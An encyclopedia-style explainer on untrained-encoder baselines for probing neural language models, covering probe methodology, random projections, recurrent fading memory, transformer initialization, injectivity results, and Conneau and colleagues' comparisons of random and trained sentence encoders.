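# Randomly initialized and untrained encoders as baselines for probing

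## What is an untrained-encoder baseline?

An untrained-encoder baseline is a control experiment in research on neural language models. To test whether a network has learned some property of language, such as the part of speech of each word, researchers often train a small classifier to predict that property from the network's internal vectors. The baseline repeats the experiment on a network of the same design whose weights are still random. Any accuracy the classifier reaches there cannot come from the network's training. Early versions of the comparison appear in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) and *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). Both report that random networks scored within a few points of trained ones on some tasks.

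### From words to vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so it first looks up a vector for each word in a sentence. This vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, is called a word embedding. In a table already trained on a large body of text, such as GloVe or fastText, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. Each word form has one vector, so *back* gets the same numbers as a noun in "the back of the house" and as a verb in "they back the bill".

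Contextual vectors remove that limitation. The network takes in the embeddings of the whole sentence and produces a new vector for each word that depends on its neighbours as well as the word itself. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the sentence one word at a time. At each step it combines the current embedding with a running state, and gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their vectors at each word. ELMo, a 2018 model, stacks two bidirectional layers.

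A transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, doesn't use the running state. Each layer updates every word's vector with a weighted mixture of other words' vectors, computing the weights from the vectors themselves, and then passes the result through a small network. This mixing ignores word order, so the model also needs information about each word's position.

The encoder is the network that turns words into vectors, whatever its architecture. Layer 0 is its word-level input representation, which contains no information from neighbouring words.

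An encoder's weights start as random numbers, and pretraining changes them. The encoder is usually trained to predict the next word, or a hidden one, across millions or billions of words, which requires no human labels. An optimizer adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction error. To study the trained encoder, a researcher freezes its weights so that they no longer change, then trains a probe on the vectors it produces. A probe is a classifier or regressor that predicts a chosen property from those vectors.

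### One probing run, from sentence to accuracy

Part-of-speech tagging assigns a word class to every word in a sentence. Zhang and Bowman give an example from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text. The tags for "Soon she was running the office" are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, *-ing* verb, determiner and noun. The full tagset has 45 tags.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this task on ELMo, and their simplest set-up contains every step. A sentence like the one above goes into a frozen ELMo model with 5.5 billion words of pretraining behind it. The first LSTM layer yields one vector per word, h₁ to h₆. For each of them the probe computes

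softmax(A hᵢ + b)

where A is a matrix with one row per tag, b is a list of 45 offsets, and softmax rescales the 45 resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the probe gives *running* a high probability of being a noun. The training procedure then adjusts A and b so that the *-ing* verb tag becomes more probable, and leaves ELMo as it was.

Hewitt and Liang trained the probe in this way on 39,832 sentences. They then ran it on development sentences from outside the training set and took the most probable tag for each word. These tags matched the annotation for 97.2% of words, which is the probe's accuracy. For comparison, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the accuracy of both the best English taggers and human annotators at about 97% in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook.

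### The inference from a high score to a learned property

A linear classifier on frozen ELMo vectors has matched systems built for part-of-speech tagging, which might suggest that ELMo learned parts of speech during pretraining. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, describes the usual inference: if the classifier does well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". Conneau and colleagues wrote instead that when a probe for verb tense succeeds, the pretrained encoder is "storing readable tense information".

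A probe's success at predicting tense shows that the vectors carry enough information for the task, in a form that this probe can use. It doesn't show that pretraining put the information there. The information may already have been present in the words and been preserved by the network. The probe may also have learned the task from its own labelled examples. That worry led Hewitt and Liang to build control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label that a probe can only memorize.

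Conneau and colleagues' results show that an encoder can store readable information that it did not learn. A probe for tense scored 89.5% on an encoder they had trained to translate English into French, and 89.2% on an untrained encoder of the same design.

Some authors go further and take a high score as evidence that the model *uses* the property when it makes its own predictions. Belinkov treats that as a separate, causal question, and a comparison with random weights cannot answer it.

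### Why chance and the majority class are weak comparisons

A probe that guessed uniformly among 45 tags would be right 2.2% of the time, so 97.2% looks very high by comparison. Another common reference point is the majority-class score, which comes from giving every item the most frequent label. Conneau and colleagues balanced their tense dataset between past and present, so its majority-class score is 50.0%.

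Both figures describe a baseline that ignores the input, and almost anything that can tell one word from another will beat it. In the *Wall Street Journal* text of the Treebank, Jurafsky and Martin count 86% of distinct words as having only one possible tag. The ambiguous words make up 55% of running text, but many of them have one tag that is much more common than the others. Giving each word the tag it had most often in the training data therefore tags about 92% of words correctly, without a neural network or any context. Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% from the same rule after cutting the vocabulary to 50,000 words and treating every other word as one unknown item. ELMo's lead is 95 points over chance but only about five over the 92% baseline.

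The per-word rule is a far better baseline, but it ignores context, whereas a network carries information between neighbouring words even when untrained. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM reached about 94%, roughly four points above the rule, and their best pretrained language model reached 97.0%. Random weights therefore provided more than half of the gain over the rule that seemed to come from learned context, at least when all the labelled data was used.

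*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general argument that comparison with random guessing does not separate the structure a model computes from the structure already present in its input. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

Nominal chance can be the wrong baseline even when there is no signal to find. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether probes could locate a signal injected into a model's activations. With the injection strength set to zero, probes on the pretrained model got 77 of 540 cases right, more than expected from a check with shuffled labels (p = 0.014, uncorrected for multiple tests). The researchers have not established why, and they compare their other results with both this score and chance.

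### Putting random weights in place of trained ones

An untrained encoder has random values for at least some of its weights, either because they were never trained or because a researcher reset them. To use one as a baseline, the researcher replaces the pretrained encoder with it and repeats the whole procedure, including training a new probe.

The baseline has the same architecture as the pretrained encoder, so information can travel between words along the same routes. Its vectors are also the same size, which matters because a longer vector gives the probe more weights to fit. For this reason, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, objected to comparing sentence encoders that output 4,096 numbers with plain averages of 300-number word embeddings, and they made their random encoders output 4,096 numbers. The probe design and labelled data also stay the same. Only the values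 of the weights differ, because pretraining has not changed the baseline's.

The cleanest untrained-encoder baseline is the pretrained model itself at initialization. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows language models through pretraining and fits its first probes at step 0, before any weights have been updated. On three groups of numeric tasks, those probes score 0.86 to 0.89, while probes with shuffled labels stay below 0.56. The proposed explanation is that individual numbers recur in both the training and test portions, so a probe can learn a value for each number from its identity alone. A high score on these tasks later in pretraining is therefore not evidence that the model encodes the comparison between two numbers.

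Random weights were used in machine learning long before they became a control for probes. Wieting and Kiela trace them to perceptrons of 1961 with a fixed random first layer. In kernel methods, which classify examples by their similarity to other examples, Rahimi and Recht showed in 2008 that a linear classifier on random nonlinear features can replace a much larger computation. In computer vision, Jarrett and colleagues (2009) and Saxe and colleagues (2011) found that image networks with random filters worked well. Much of this older work aimed to get useful features with little computation, while probing studies use the same kind of features to measure how well a probe can do without any training of the encoder.

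### Two kinds of untrained encoder

A fully random encoder, such as the one Zhang and Bowman used, has random word embeddings as well as random layers above them. Every word in the vocabulary still has its own fixed vector, so a probe can tell *cat* from *of*, but *cat* is no closer to *dog* than to any other word. Researchers can use this encoder to measure how well a probe does when it gets nothing from pretraining, only word identity, the architecture and the labelled examples.

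A random contextualizer keeps the pretrained word embeddings and has random weights in every layer above them. Conneau and colleagues used random LSTMs and convolutional networks on top of pretrained fastText vectors. Comparing a trained encoder with this baseline shows only whether the trained upper layers add anything to what the embeddings already supply. A random contextualizer can score well because its embeddings are good, so a high score doesn't show that a property was available without pretraining.

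Papers do not always distinguish between randomizing a whole model and randomizing only the layers above its embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Conneau and colleagues for probes that succeed on "randomized embeddings", which could easily mislead readers because the word vectors were pretrained. The paper does make the distinction in its own experiments. It resets all of BERT for part-of-speech tagging and sentiment. To test whether a language model represents where places are, it randomizes the transformer layers but leaves the embeddings fixed, because the claim being tested is that the layers build something beyond the embeddings.

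Some baselines drop the upper layers. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of how the BERT-like model RoBERTa develops during pretraining, gave each word type either a random vector or its GloVe vector and trained a linear classifier directly on those vectors. Such a baseline controls for word identity or for pretrained embeddings, but it leaves out the mixing of neighbouring words that even an untrained network performs.

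### Gain over random

Gain over random is the pretrained encoder's probe score minus that of an untrained encoder of the same architecture:

gain over random = S(pretrained) − S(untrained)

Here S is the probe's score on held-out data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this increment as the quantity of interest. The following table uses invented accuracies to show the arithmetic.

| Encoder | Word embeddings | Layers above | Invented accuracy | Pretrained encoder's gain over it |
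|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | pretrained | pretrained | 96% | – |
| Random contextualizer | pretrained | random | 92% | 96 − 92 = 4 points |
| Fully random | random | random | 88% | 96 − 88 = 8 points |

A paper could report either gain from the same experiment, so readers need to know which untrained encoder was the baseline to interpret the number. The difference between the two untrained encoders, also four points here, is what pretrained embeddings contribute when the layers above them are random. They may contribute more or less when those layers are trained.

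A gain of four points can be large. Going from 92% to 96% accuracy halves the errors, and on a task where human annotators reach about 97%, there is little room for a larger gain.

The untrained score also depends on which random weights the researcher draws, though Zhang and Bowman's two draws scored almost the same at the first LSTM layer (93.7% and 93.8%). Wieting and Kiela averaged over five draws, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 to count how often a random network did at least as well as the pretrained one. Wieting and Kiela also subtracted the best score among three random architectures, which is harder to beat than the score of a single untrained copy of the encoder under test.

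## Why can a probe read linguistic labels from random weights?

An encoder with random weights is a fixed function once those weights are frozen. It always maps the same sentence to the same vectors and almost always maps different sentences to different vectors. A probe with enough labelled examples can therefore learn which vectors go with which labels, as it could with any other consistent code for words. The number of examples it needs depends on how the architecture combines each word with its context.

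### Random projection and extra dimensions

The simplest untrained encoder is a single random matrix. In Wieting and Kiela's version, the matrix W has 4,096 rows and d = 300 columns, with entries drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d. It multiplies the pretrained embedding of every word, and a pooling step (the mean, sum or maximum over the words) turns the results into one sentence vector:

h = pool(We₁, …, Weₙ)

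The random projection multiplies all distances between embeddings by nearly the same factor, so if *cat* was close to *dog* in the GloVe table, it is still close after the projection. Suppose two embeddings differ by a vector v. Each row of W turns v into a random weighted sum of its entries, and the square of this sum averages |v|²/(3d). The squared distance after projection adds up 4,096 of these squares, so most of the random variation cancels. At these sizes, distances grow by a factor of about 2.1, give or take roughly 1%. More generally, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that, for any N points, a random projection into a number of dimensions proportional to (log N)/ε² very probably keeps all pairwise distances, after rescaling, within a fraction ε of their original values.

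The lemma explains why random projection does little harm. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains how it can help. Take N points in D dimensions with no special alignment among them. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two classes, and Cover counted how many of these a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If N is no larger than D, the count includes every possible division. At N = 2D it is exactly half of them, and in high dimensions the share soon drops towards zero beyond that. A thousand sentences with arbitrary labels are therefore almost never separable in 300 dimensions and always separable in 4,096.

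The extra dimensions help only if the expansion is nonlinear. Multiplying by W alone leaves the points in a 300-dimensional subspace of the larger space, and any linear probe there has an equivalent on the original 300 numbers. In Wieting and Kiela's encoder, the nonlinearity comes from taking the maximum over words or from an optional step that sets negative values to zero. With mean pooling and without that step, a linear probe can represent only what it could already represent on the average embedding. LSTMs and transformers have nonlinear functions built in.

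Cover's count includes nonsense labels, so a probe that separates its training examples may still fail on new ones. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe for sentiment on 300 labelled tweets and tested it on 59 others. On a GPT-2 model with random features, the probe classified 85.7% of the training tweets correctly but was nearly useless on the test tweets, at 57.8%. With pretrained features, the scores were 95.3% and 86.3%. The test set is tiny, but that is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between training and test scores with random features.

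### Recurrence and fading memory

A projection handles each word separately, so it can't help with a word like *back*, whose tag depends on its neighbours. Recurrent networks bring the neighbours in even when nobody has trained them. The clearest case is the echo-state network, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001 for predicting sequences. It has a random recurrent part, known as the reservoir, and the only weights that training changes are those of a linear output layer. In Wieting and Kiela's notation, lightly simplified, the state after word i is

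h̃ᵢ = f(Wⁱⁿeᵢ + Wʰhᵢ₋₁ + b)

hᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ₋₁ + αh̃ᵢ

Here Wⁱⁿ, Wʰ and b are random and fixed, and f is an activation function. The leak rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the new candidate h̃ᵢ replaces at each step.

If f is close to linear and b is small, we can unroll these equations. The current word enters the state as αWⁱⁿeᵢ. The previous word enters the same way, then passes once through the matrix A = (1 − α)I + αWʰ, where I is the identity matrix. The word before that passes through A twice, and so on. Each distance from the current word has its own random transformation, so the state after "dog bites" differs from the state after "bites dog".

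Repeated multiplication by A should also make old words fade. The usual condition is that the spectral radius of Wʰ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In most cases this gives the network the echo state property, meaning that the input history alone determines the state and the influence of any earlier state fades as new input arrives (fading memory). In a network whose state is one number, with Wʰ = 0.5 and α = 1, a word three steps back keeps 0.5³ = 12.5% of its original weight. Lowering α to 0.5 raises the factor per step to 0.75, so the same word keeps 42%, but it also halves the initial weight of each new word.

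Wieting and Kiela do not settle whether randomly initialized LSTMs have the echo state property, but an LSTM's gates do make the influence of earlier inputs fade in a similar way, at least when the initial weights are small. Each gate applies a sigmoid function to a random weighted sum, and small weights keep that sum near zero, where the sigmoid is about 0.5. At every step, the LSTM therefore keeps roughly half of its old cell state and adds roughly half of the new candidate. Most of a word's contribution disappears within a few steps, so the nearest neighbours should be the easiest context to recover. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to identify neighbouring words. In a bidirectional LSTM, the right-to-left half does the same for the words that follow.

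### A worked example with three words

Take a vocabulary of three words and give each a random number: *the* is 2, *they* is −1 and *back* is 1. For the second word of a pair, a tiny encoder combines the previous word's number p and the current word's number c through a random 2 × 2 matrix:

h₁ = 0.6p − 0.2c

h₂ = 0.1p + 0.8c

| Pair | p | c | Vector for the second word | Its tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
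| *the back* | 2 | 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | noun |
| *they back* | −1 | 1 | (−0.8, 0.7) | verb |
| *back the* | 1 | 2 | (0.2, 1.7) | determiner |

Neither h₁ nor h₂ belongs to one word any more. A linear probe can still recover both words:

p = 1.6h₁ + 0.4h₂

c = −0.2h₁ + 1.2h₂

For *they back* this gives the correct values, p = −1.28 + 0.28 = −1 and c = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. This method works for almost any matrix, because a square matrix with entries drawn from a continuous distribution has an inverse with probability one. The probe finds suitable weights by fitting labelled examples, without access to the matrix.

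The probe can now tag *back* from the sign of 1.6h₁ + 0.4h₂, which is positive after *the* and negative after *they*. A classifier that knew only the word *back* would have to give the same tag both times. The encoder keeps the previous word in a form the probe can use, but it has learned nothing about nouns, verbs or determiners. The probe learned the grammar from the labelled examples.

The probe makes a mistake if we add a fourth word, *a*, with the random number −3. The encoder preserves this number perfectly, so the probe recovers p = −3 for *a back*, but because p is negative, it picks the wrong tag, verb. The random numbers don't show that *a* resembles *the*, so the probe needs a labelled example of each. Even with both examples, no single threshold on p separates 2 and −3 from −1. By Cover's argument, longer random vectors would solve that problem, but the probe would still need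 the examples. Pretrained vectors for *a* and *the* are probably close together, so a probe trained on only one of them has a fair chance of tagging correctly with the other.

### A word's path through an untrained transformer

In a transformer with learned position vectors, such as BERT, each token (a word or part of a word) enters as the sum of a word embedding and a position vector, x = E + P. The first attention layer then gives every pair of tokens a score,

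score(t, s) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xₛ) / √d

and softmax turns the scores for token t into weights. The output for t is the weighted sum of the vectors W_V xₛ. In a trained model, W_Q and W_K make some tokens count far more than others. At initialization they are independent random matrices. The scores scatter around zero and have nothing to do with relevance.

If all attention scores were exactly zero, each of n tokens would get the weight 1/n. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) base their analysis in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* on this uniform attention. They prove that it holds in the limit of infinitely wide queries and keys, and their simulations at a width of about 512 closely match the resulting theory. With uniform attention, the output at every position is W_V x̄, where x̄ is the average of all the token vectors. *Mind the Gap* (2024) treats this as an extreme case in which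 subtracting the uniform part of the attention matrix leaves nothing to carry a signal.

A network made only of such layers would lose the individual words at once. The residual connection prevents this by adding each layer's input back to its output, so token t leaves the attention layer as

xₜ + W_V x̄

The first attention layer keeps the word's own vector and adds a transformed average of the sentence. Twenty unrelated vectors of equal length largely cancel when averaged, so the squared length of x̄ is a twentieth of a single token's. If W_V roughly preserves length, the added context has about 5% of the word's own squared length. An untrained LSTM gives the nearest word a much larger share. Uniform attention gives an adjacent word the same weight as one at the far end of the sentence, so the average is a poor guide to whether *back* follows *the* or *they*. In decoder-only models such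 as GPT-2, each token averages only over itself and the tokens before it, so the average does differ between positions.

The residual path carries the sum of each token's word embedding and position vector. Averaging these sums over a sentence loses the word order, because the result is the mean embedding plus the mean position vector, which is the same for every sentence of a given length. With exactly uniform attention and no mask on later tokens, the first layer would therefore add the same average to the tokens of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The small network after the attention step then applies a random nonlinear function to each token's combined word and position information, so the averages from the second layer on depend on which word was in which position.

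### Initialization scale, depth and normalization

How evenly attention spreads depends on the size of the initial query and key weights. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, write the standard deviation of the attention scores as β√(log T) for a sequence of T tokens. In the limit of very long sequences, they find a sharp transition at β = √2 for unrelated tokens of standard length. Attention is approximately uniform below this value, while above it each token attends to the handful of others that score highest under the random weights. At twice the critical value, the effective number is about two. Query and key weights are commonly initialized with variance 1/d, which gives scores a standard deviation of about 1. For 512 tokens, β is then about 0.4, well within the range where attention is approximately uniform.

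Depth matters more. Every layer adds another shared average, so the tokens of a sentence gradually come to resemble one another. Noci and colleagues derive formulas for this in a simplified transformer with uniform attention, linear activations and no normalization. Applied to n unrelated tokens of equal length, with attention and feed-forward branches at full strength, their formulas give an average similarity (the cosine of the angle between two tokens) of

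(2ᴸ − 1) / (2ᴸ − 1 + n)

after L layers. For a sentence of 20 tokens this is 0.05 after one layer, 0.43 after four and 0.995 after twelve. Multiplying the output of each branch by 1/√L keeps the similarity near 0.08 however deep the network is. Without residual connections the collapse is far faster: Noci and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Dong and colleagues that the tokens then converge to identical vectors at a doubly exponential rate.

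Vectors with a similarity of 0.995 can still carry information about individual words. In the simplified model, only about half a percent of the squared length distinguishes one token from another in the same sentence, but that remainder is exact, and a probe with large enough weights could amplify it. The probe would need more careful fitting, and any noise in the vectors would hurt it more.

Layer normalization centres each vector and rescales it to a fixed length. It does not stop the tokens' vectors from aligning, and its effect on the balance between a word's own vector and what the branches add depends on where it is applied. The original design normalizes after the residual addition, so whenever a branch adds something unrelated to the word, the rescaling shrinks the word's share. Many later models normalize only the copy that goes into the branch. The word's own vector then keeps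 its original size on the residual path, while the size of the branch's output no longer depends on the size of the embeddings. If the initial embeddings are small, the outputs of the first few branches can outweigh them.

"Untrained BERT" is therefore not one well-defined baseline, since its vectors change with the initialization. Still, there is some reason to expect common initializations to work well for probing. Giorlandino and Goldt tracked token similarity through the layers of an untrained BERT model on short stories and found that strong residual connections kept this similarity from reaching 1, as their theory predicts. They also tried to train 60-layer BERT models from bad initializations, and those with collapsed tokens or saturated attention failed to learn. Architectures in practical use have been selected for trainability, which tends to favour initializations that keep words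 distinguishable.

### An encoder cannot add information about a label

None of these mechanisms creates knowledge of grammar, and in one precise sense pretraining doesn't either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

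H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left over once the vector is known. The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem about this quantity. Applying a function to R can lose information about T but never add any. An encoder is a function of the sentence S, so

I(T; encoder(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Now suppose that the encoder is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output. Then an inverse function can recover the sentence from the vectors. Applying the inequality to this inverse gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; encoder(S)). Because the reverse inequality also holds, the encoder's output contains exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself.

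Pimentel and colleagues give the example of the word *love*, which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The words in each sentence and their order determine which role it has. An encoder that preserves the words and their order therefore preserves the information needed to identify the role, whether or not anything in the encoder corresponds to subjects and objects.

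Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives every word in every context a unique vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so the probability that two vectors are identical should be zero. They note that this would hold even for vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. Their reasoning doesn't depend on training. If the assumption holds for both pretrained BERT and a randomly initialized copy, the two contain the same information about part of speech, syntax and everything else.

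### What the injectivity theorem proves at random initialization

Five years later, a proof replaced the assumption for one important family of models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. If the weights come from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or uniform one, then with probability one all different prompts have different vectors at their last token. The proof for random initialization has four steps:

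1. Fix two different prompts and define h(θ) as the squared distance between their last-token vectors, as a function of the weights θ.
2. Every component of the network is real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. One setting of the weights with h(θ) > 0 rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, switch off all the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ earlier, set one attention head to copy from the position where they differ.
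4. Weights from a continuous distribution land in a set without volume with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them together.

Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that any finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves the property. Pretraining neither creates it nor destroys it.

The theorem covers causal transformers whose parameters are all random, so it doesn't apply to LSTMs, BERT, or a random contextualizer, which has fixed, pretrained embeddings. Ordinary initialization schemes don't quite meet the condition either, because they often set biases to exactly zero and normalization gains to exactly one. The argument at initialization should still hold in that case, since the weight settings in step 3 can use the same values. It fails when two words have identical embeddings. Zhang and Bowman mapped rare words to a single unknown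 item, so the distinctions between those words were lost before encoding.

Attention and normalization lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that transformers are not strictly invertible, but are invertible on the inputs a language model can actually receive. Token sequences are scattered points in a large vector space, so a function can merge many vectors without merging any two of those points.

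Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a guarantee that two vectors are not exactly equal is weak in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in several trained models, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, meaning no two prompts had the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found some with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Both experiments used pretrained models. For random weights, the theorem rules out exact collisions but sets no minimum distance.

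### Equal information, unequal ease of extraction

If both encoders are injective, their vectors carry the same information about the labels, so a higher probe score for the pretrained one must mean that the labels are easier to extract from its vectors, meaning that predicting them takes less labelled data or a simpler probe. Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how large such differences can be. They used the strongest probes they could train to estimate how much uncertainty about part-of-speech tags in eleven languages remained given different inputs. One input was a fastText vector for each word, and another was an arbitrary vector for each word that the probe adjusted during training. Both only identify the word, so an ideal probe would do equally well on either. In Turkish, however, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.88 bits with the arbitrary vectors.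 In English it was 0.39 and 0.64 bits.

If BERT's contextual vectors are unique, they contain at least as much information about a word's tag as the word itself does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was worse than for fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to finite training data. Their study was designed to measure information, but it also measured, in part, how easily a probe could extract it. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one, and codelength is a later attempt at one.

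What can be recovered from a model's internal vectors depends on how they are read as well as on what they contain. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the internal vectors of a trained GPT-2. It works from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. This requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position, while a linear probe on a single vector has neither.

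In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a causal test on language models with random and trained weights. The test copies part of a model's internal state from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. A learned map determines which part to copy, and the researchers varied how powerful this map could be. With sufficiently powerful nonlinear maps, randomly initialized models matched the algorithm in 100% of cases on a task that requires choosing which of two names correctly finishes a sentence, although an untrained model can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

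## How close do random sentence encoders come to trained ones?

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector. In the late 2010s researchers trained such encoders on translation, inference and other tasks, and two studies compared them with random versions. The best random encoders came within a few points of the trained ones on most tasks, and sometimes beat them. All the random encoders used pretrained word embeddings, so they are random contextualizers.

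### Ten probing tasks and three architectures

Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Two tasks cover surface facts, namely the sentence's length (in six bins) and which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three cover syntax and require the probe to estimate the depth of the parse tree, identify the sequence of phrases just below the top of the tree, or detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped. Another three cover the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is. In the last two, the probe has to detect whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, or whether two coordinate clauses have been swapped.

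The study covers three architectures, all of which start from the same frozen fastText embeddings. BiLSTM-max is a two-layer bidirectional LSTM that produces a vector for every word, then keeps the largest value in each dimension across all words. BiLSTM-last uses the last hidden state instead. The third is a gated convolutional network with eight layers. Each layer combines three neighbouring positions and uses gates to control what passes through. The network adds position information to the embeddings and, like BiLSTM-max, keeps the largest value in each dimension at the end.

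Conneau and colleagues trained each architecture on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German and Finnish. The other four were reproducing the input sentence (an autoencoder), writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence (SkipThought), and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares the untrained encoders with those trained on French translation, with the average of the word embeddings as a baseline. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

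| Task | Averaged embeddings | BiLSTM-max, untrained | BiLSTM-max, trained | BiLSTM-last, untrained | BiLSTM-last, trained | Convolutional, untrained | Convolutional, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 36.7 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 84.8 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 17.1 | 41.3 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 28.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 44.6 |
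| Top phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 47.5 | 77.6 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 87.9 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 88.8 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 74.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 86.6 |
| Replaced word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| Swapped clauses | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 72.0 |

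With 10,000 test sentences, a score near 70% has a standard error of about half a point, so differences of less than a point mean little. The paper also gives only one score for each untrained encoder and doesn't indicate how much it would change under another random draw.

### The size of the gain depends on the architecture

Averaged over all tasks except the two surface ones, training on French translation improves BiLSTM-max by 4.7 points, BiLSTM-last by 7.8 and the convolutional network by 13.7. BiLSTM-max and the convolutional network score much closer to each other after training than before, so most of the difference between their gains comes from their untrained scores.

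Untrained BiLSTM-max is a strong baseline mainly because it records word order. Averaged embeddings discard order, so they score about 50% at detecting swapped words, while the untrained LSTM scores 70.6%. It also beats averaged embeddings by 13.5 points at detecting swapped clauses, but has no measurable advantage on tense. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence for 95.2% of the test sentences, so averaged embeddings can reflect it without identifying the main verb. The same pattern holds for subject number in only 75.9% of sentences and object number in 78.7%, and the trained encoder has a clearer advantage on those two tasks.

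Random recurrent networks gradually lose information about the words they read earlier, and the scores of untrained BiLSTM-last are consistent with this. Its vector preserves sentence length and word content poorly. A probe detects swapped words no better than chance, because the swap can happen anywhere in the sentence and the final state retains little information about most of the sentence. Yet on top phrases, untrained BiLSTM-last beats untrained BiLSTM-max by 4.5 points. The words at the edges of a sentence may be enough to narrow down its overall structure, but the paper doesn't test this.

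The untrained convolutional network does worse than averaged embeddings on six of the ten tasks, so random layers can also make good embeddings harder to use. On top phrases, the trained network scores 30.1 points higher than its untrained copy but only 9.5 points higher than averaged embeddings. Much of the gain over the untrained copy therefore comes from undoing the damage done by the random layers. A paper that reported only that gain would make this training look about three times as useful as a comparison with averaged embeddings would.

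### Training can make a property harder to read

Training sometimes lowers probing accuracy below that of the random encoder. A probe on the untrained BiLSTM-max is 88.8% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Accuracy falls to 58.3% after the encoder is trained on French translation, and to 17.5% after it is trained as an autoencoder.

The autoencoder result is surprising because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce every word of the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the words are still encoded, but in a complex form that the probe can't easily extract. If so, the score drops because the information is harder to extract, not because it is lost. A random LSTM with max pooling leaves much of each word embedding easy to extract, whereas the autoencoder can use any code that its own decoder can undo.

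Training on parse trees, by contrast, raises BiLSTM-max's scores on two syntactic tasks, from 46.2% to 63.8% on tree depth and from 71.8% to 89.6% on top phrases. These are the largest gains on both tasks. But the training trees came from the same automatic parser that supplied the labels for the probing tasks. On subject number, this encoder scores 95.1%, although only 88.0% of the labels that Conneau and colleagues checked by hand were correct. The encoder has learned to repeat the parser's mistakes, so these gains are a poor measure of how much syntax it learned from training.

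A BiLSTM-max encoder trained on about a million sentence pairs for natural language inference scores below its untrained copy on all ten probing tasks. It scores 65.1% on swapped words, compared with 70.6% for the untrained copy, and 80.7% on subject number, compared with 85.8%.

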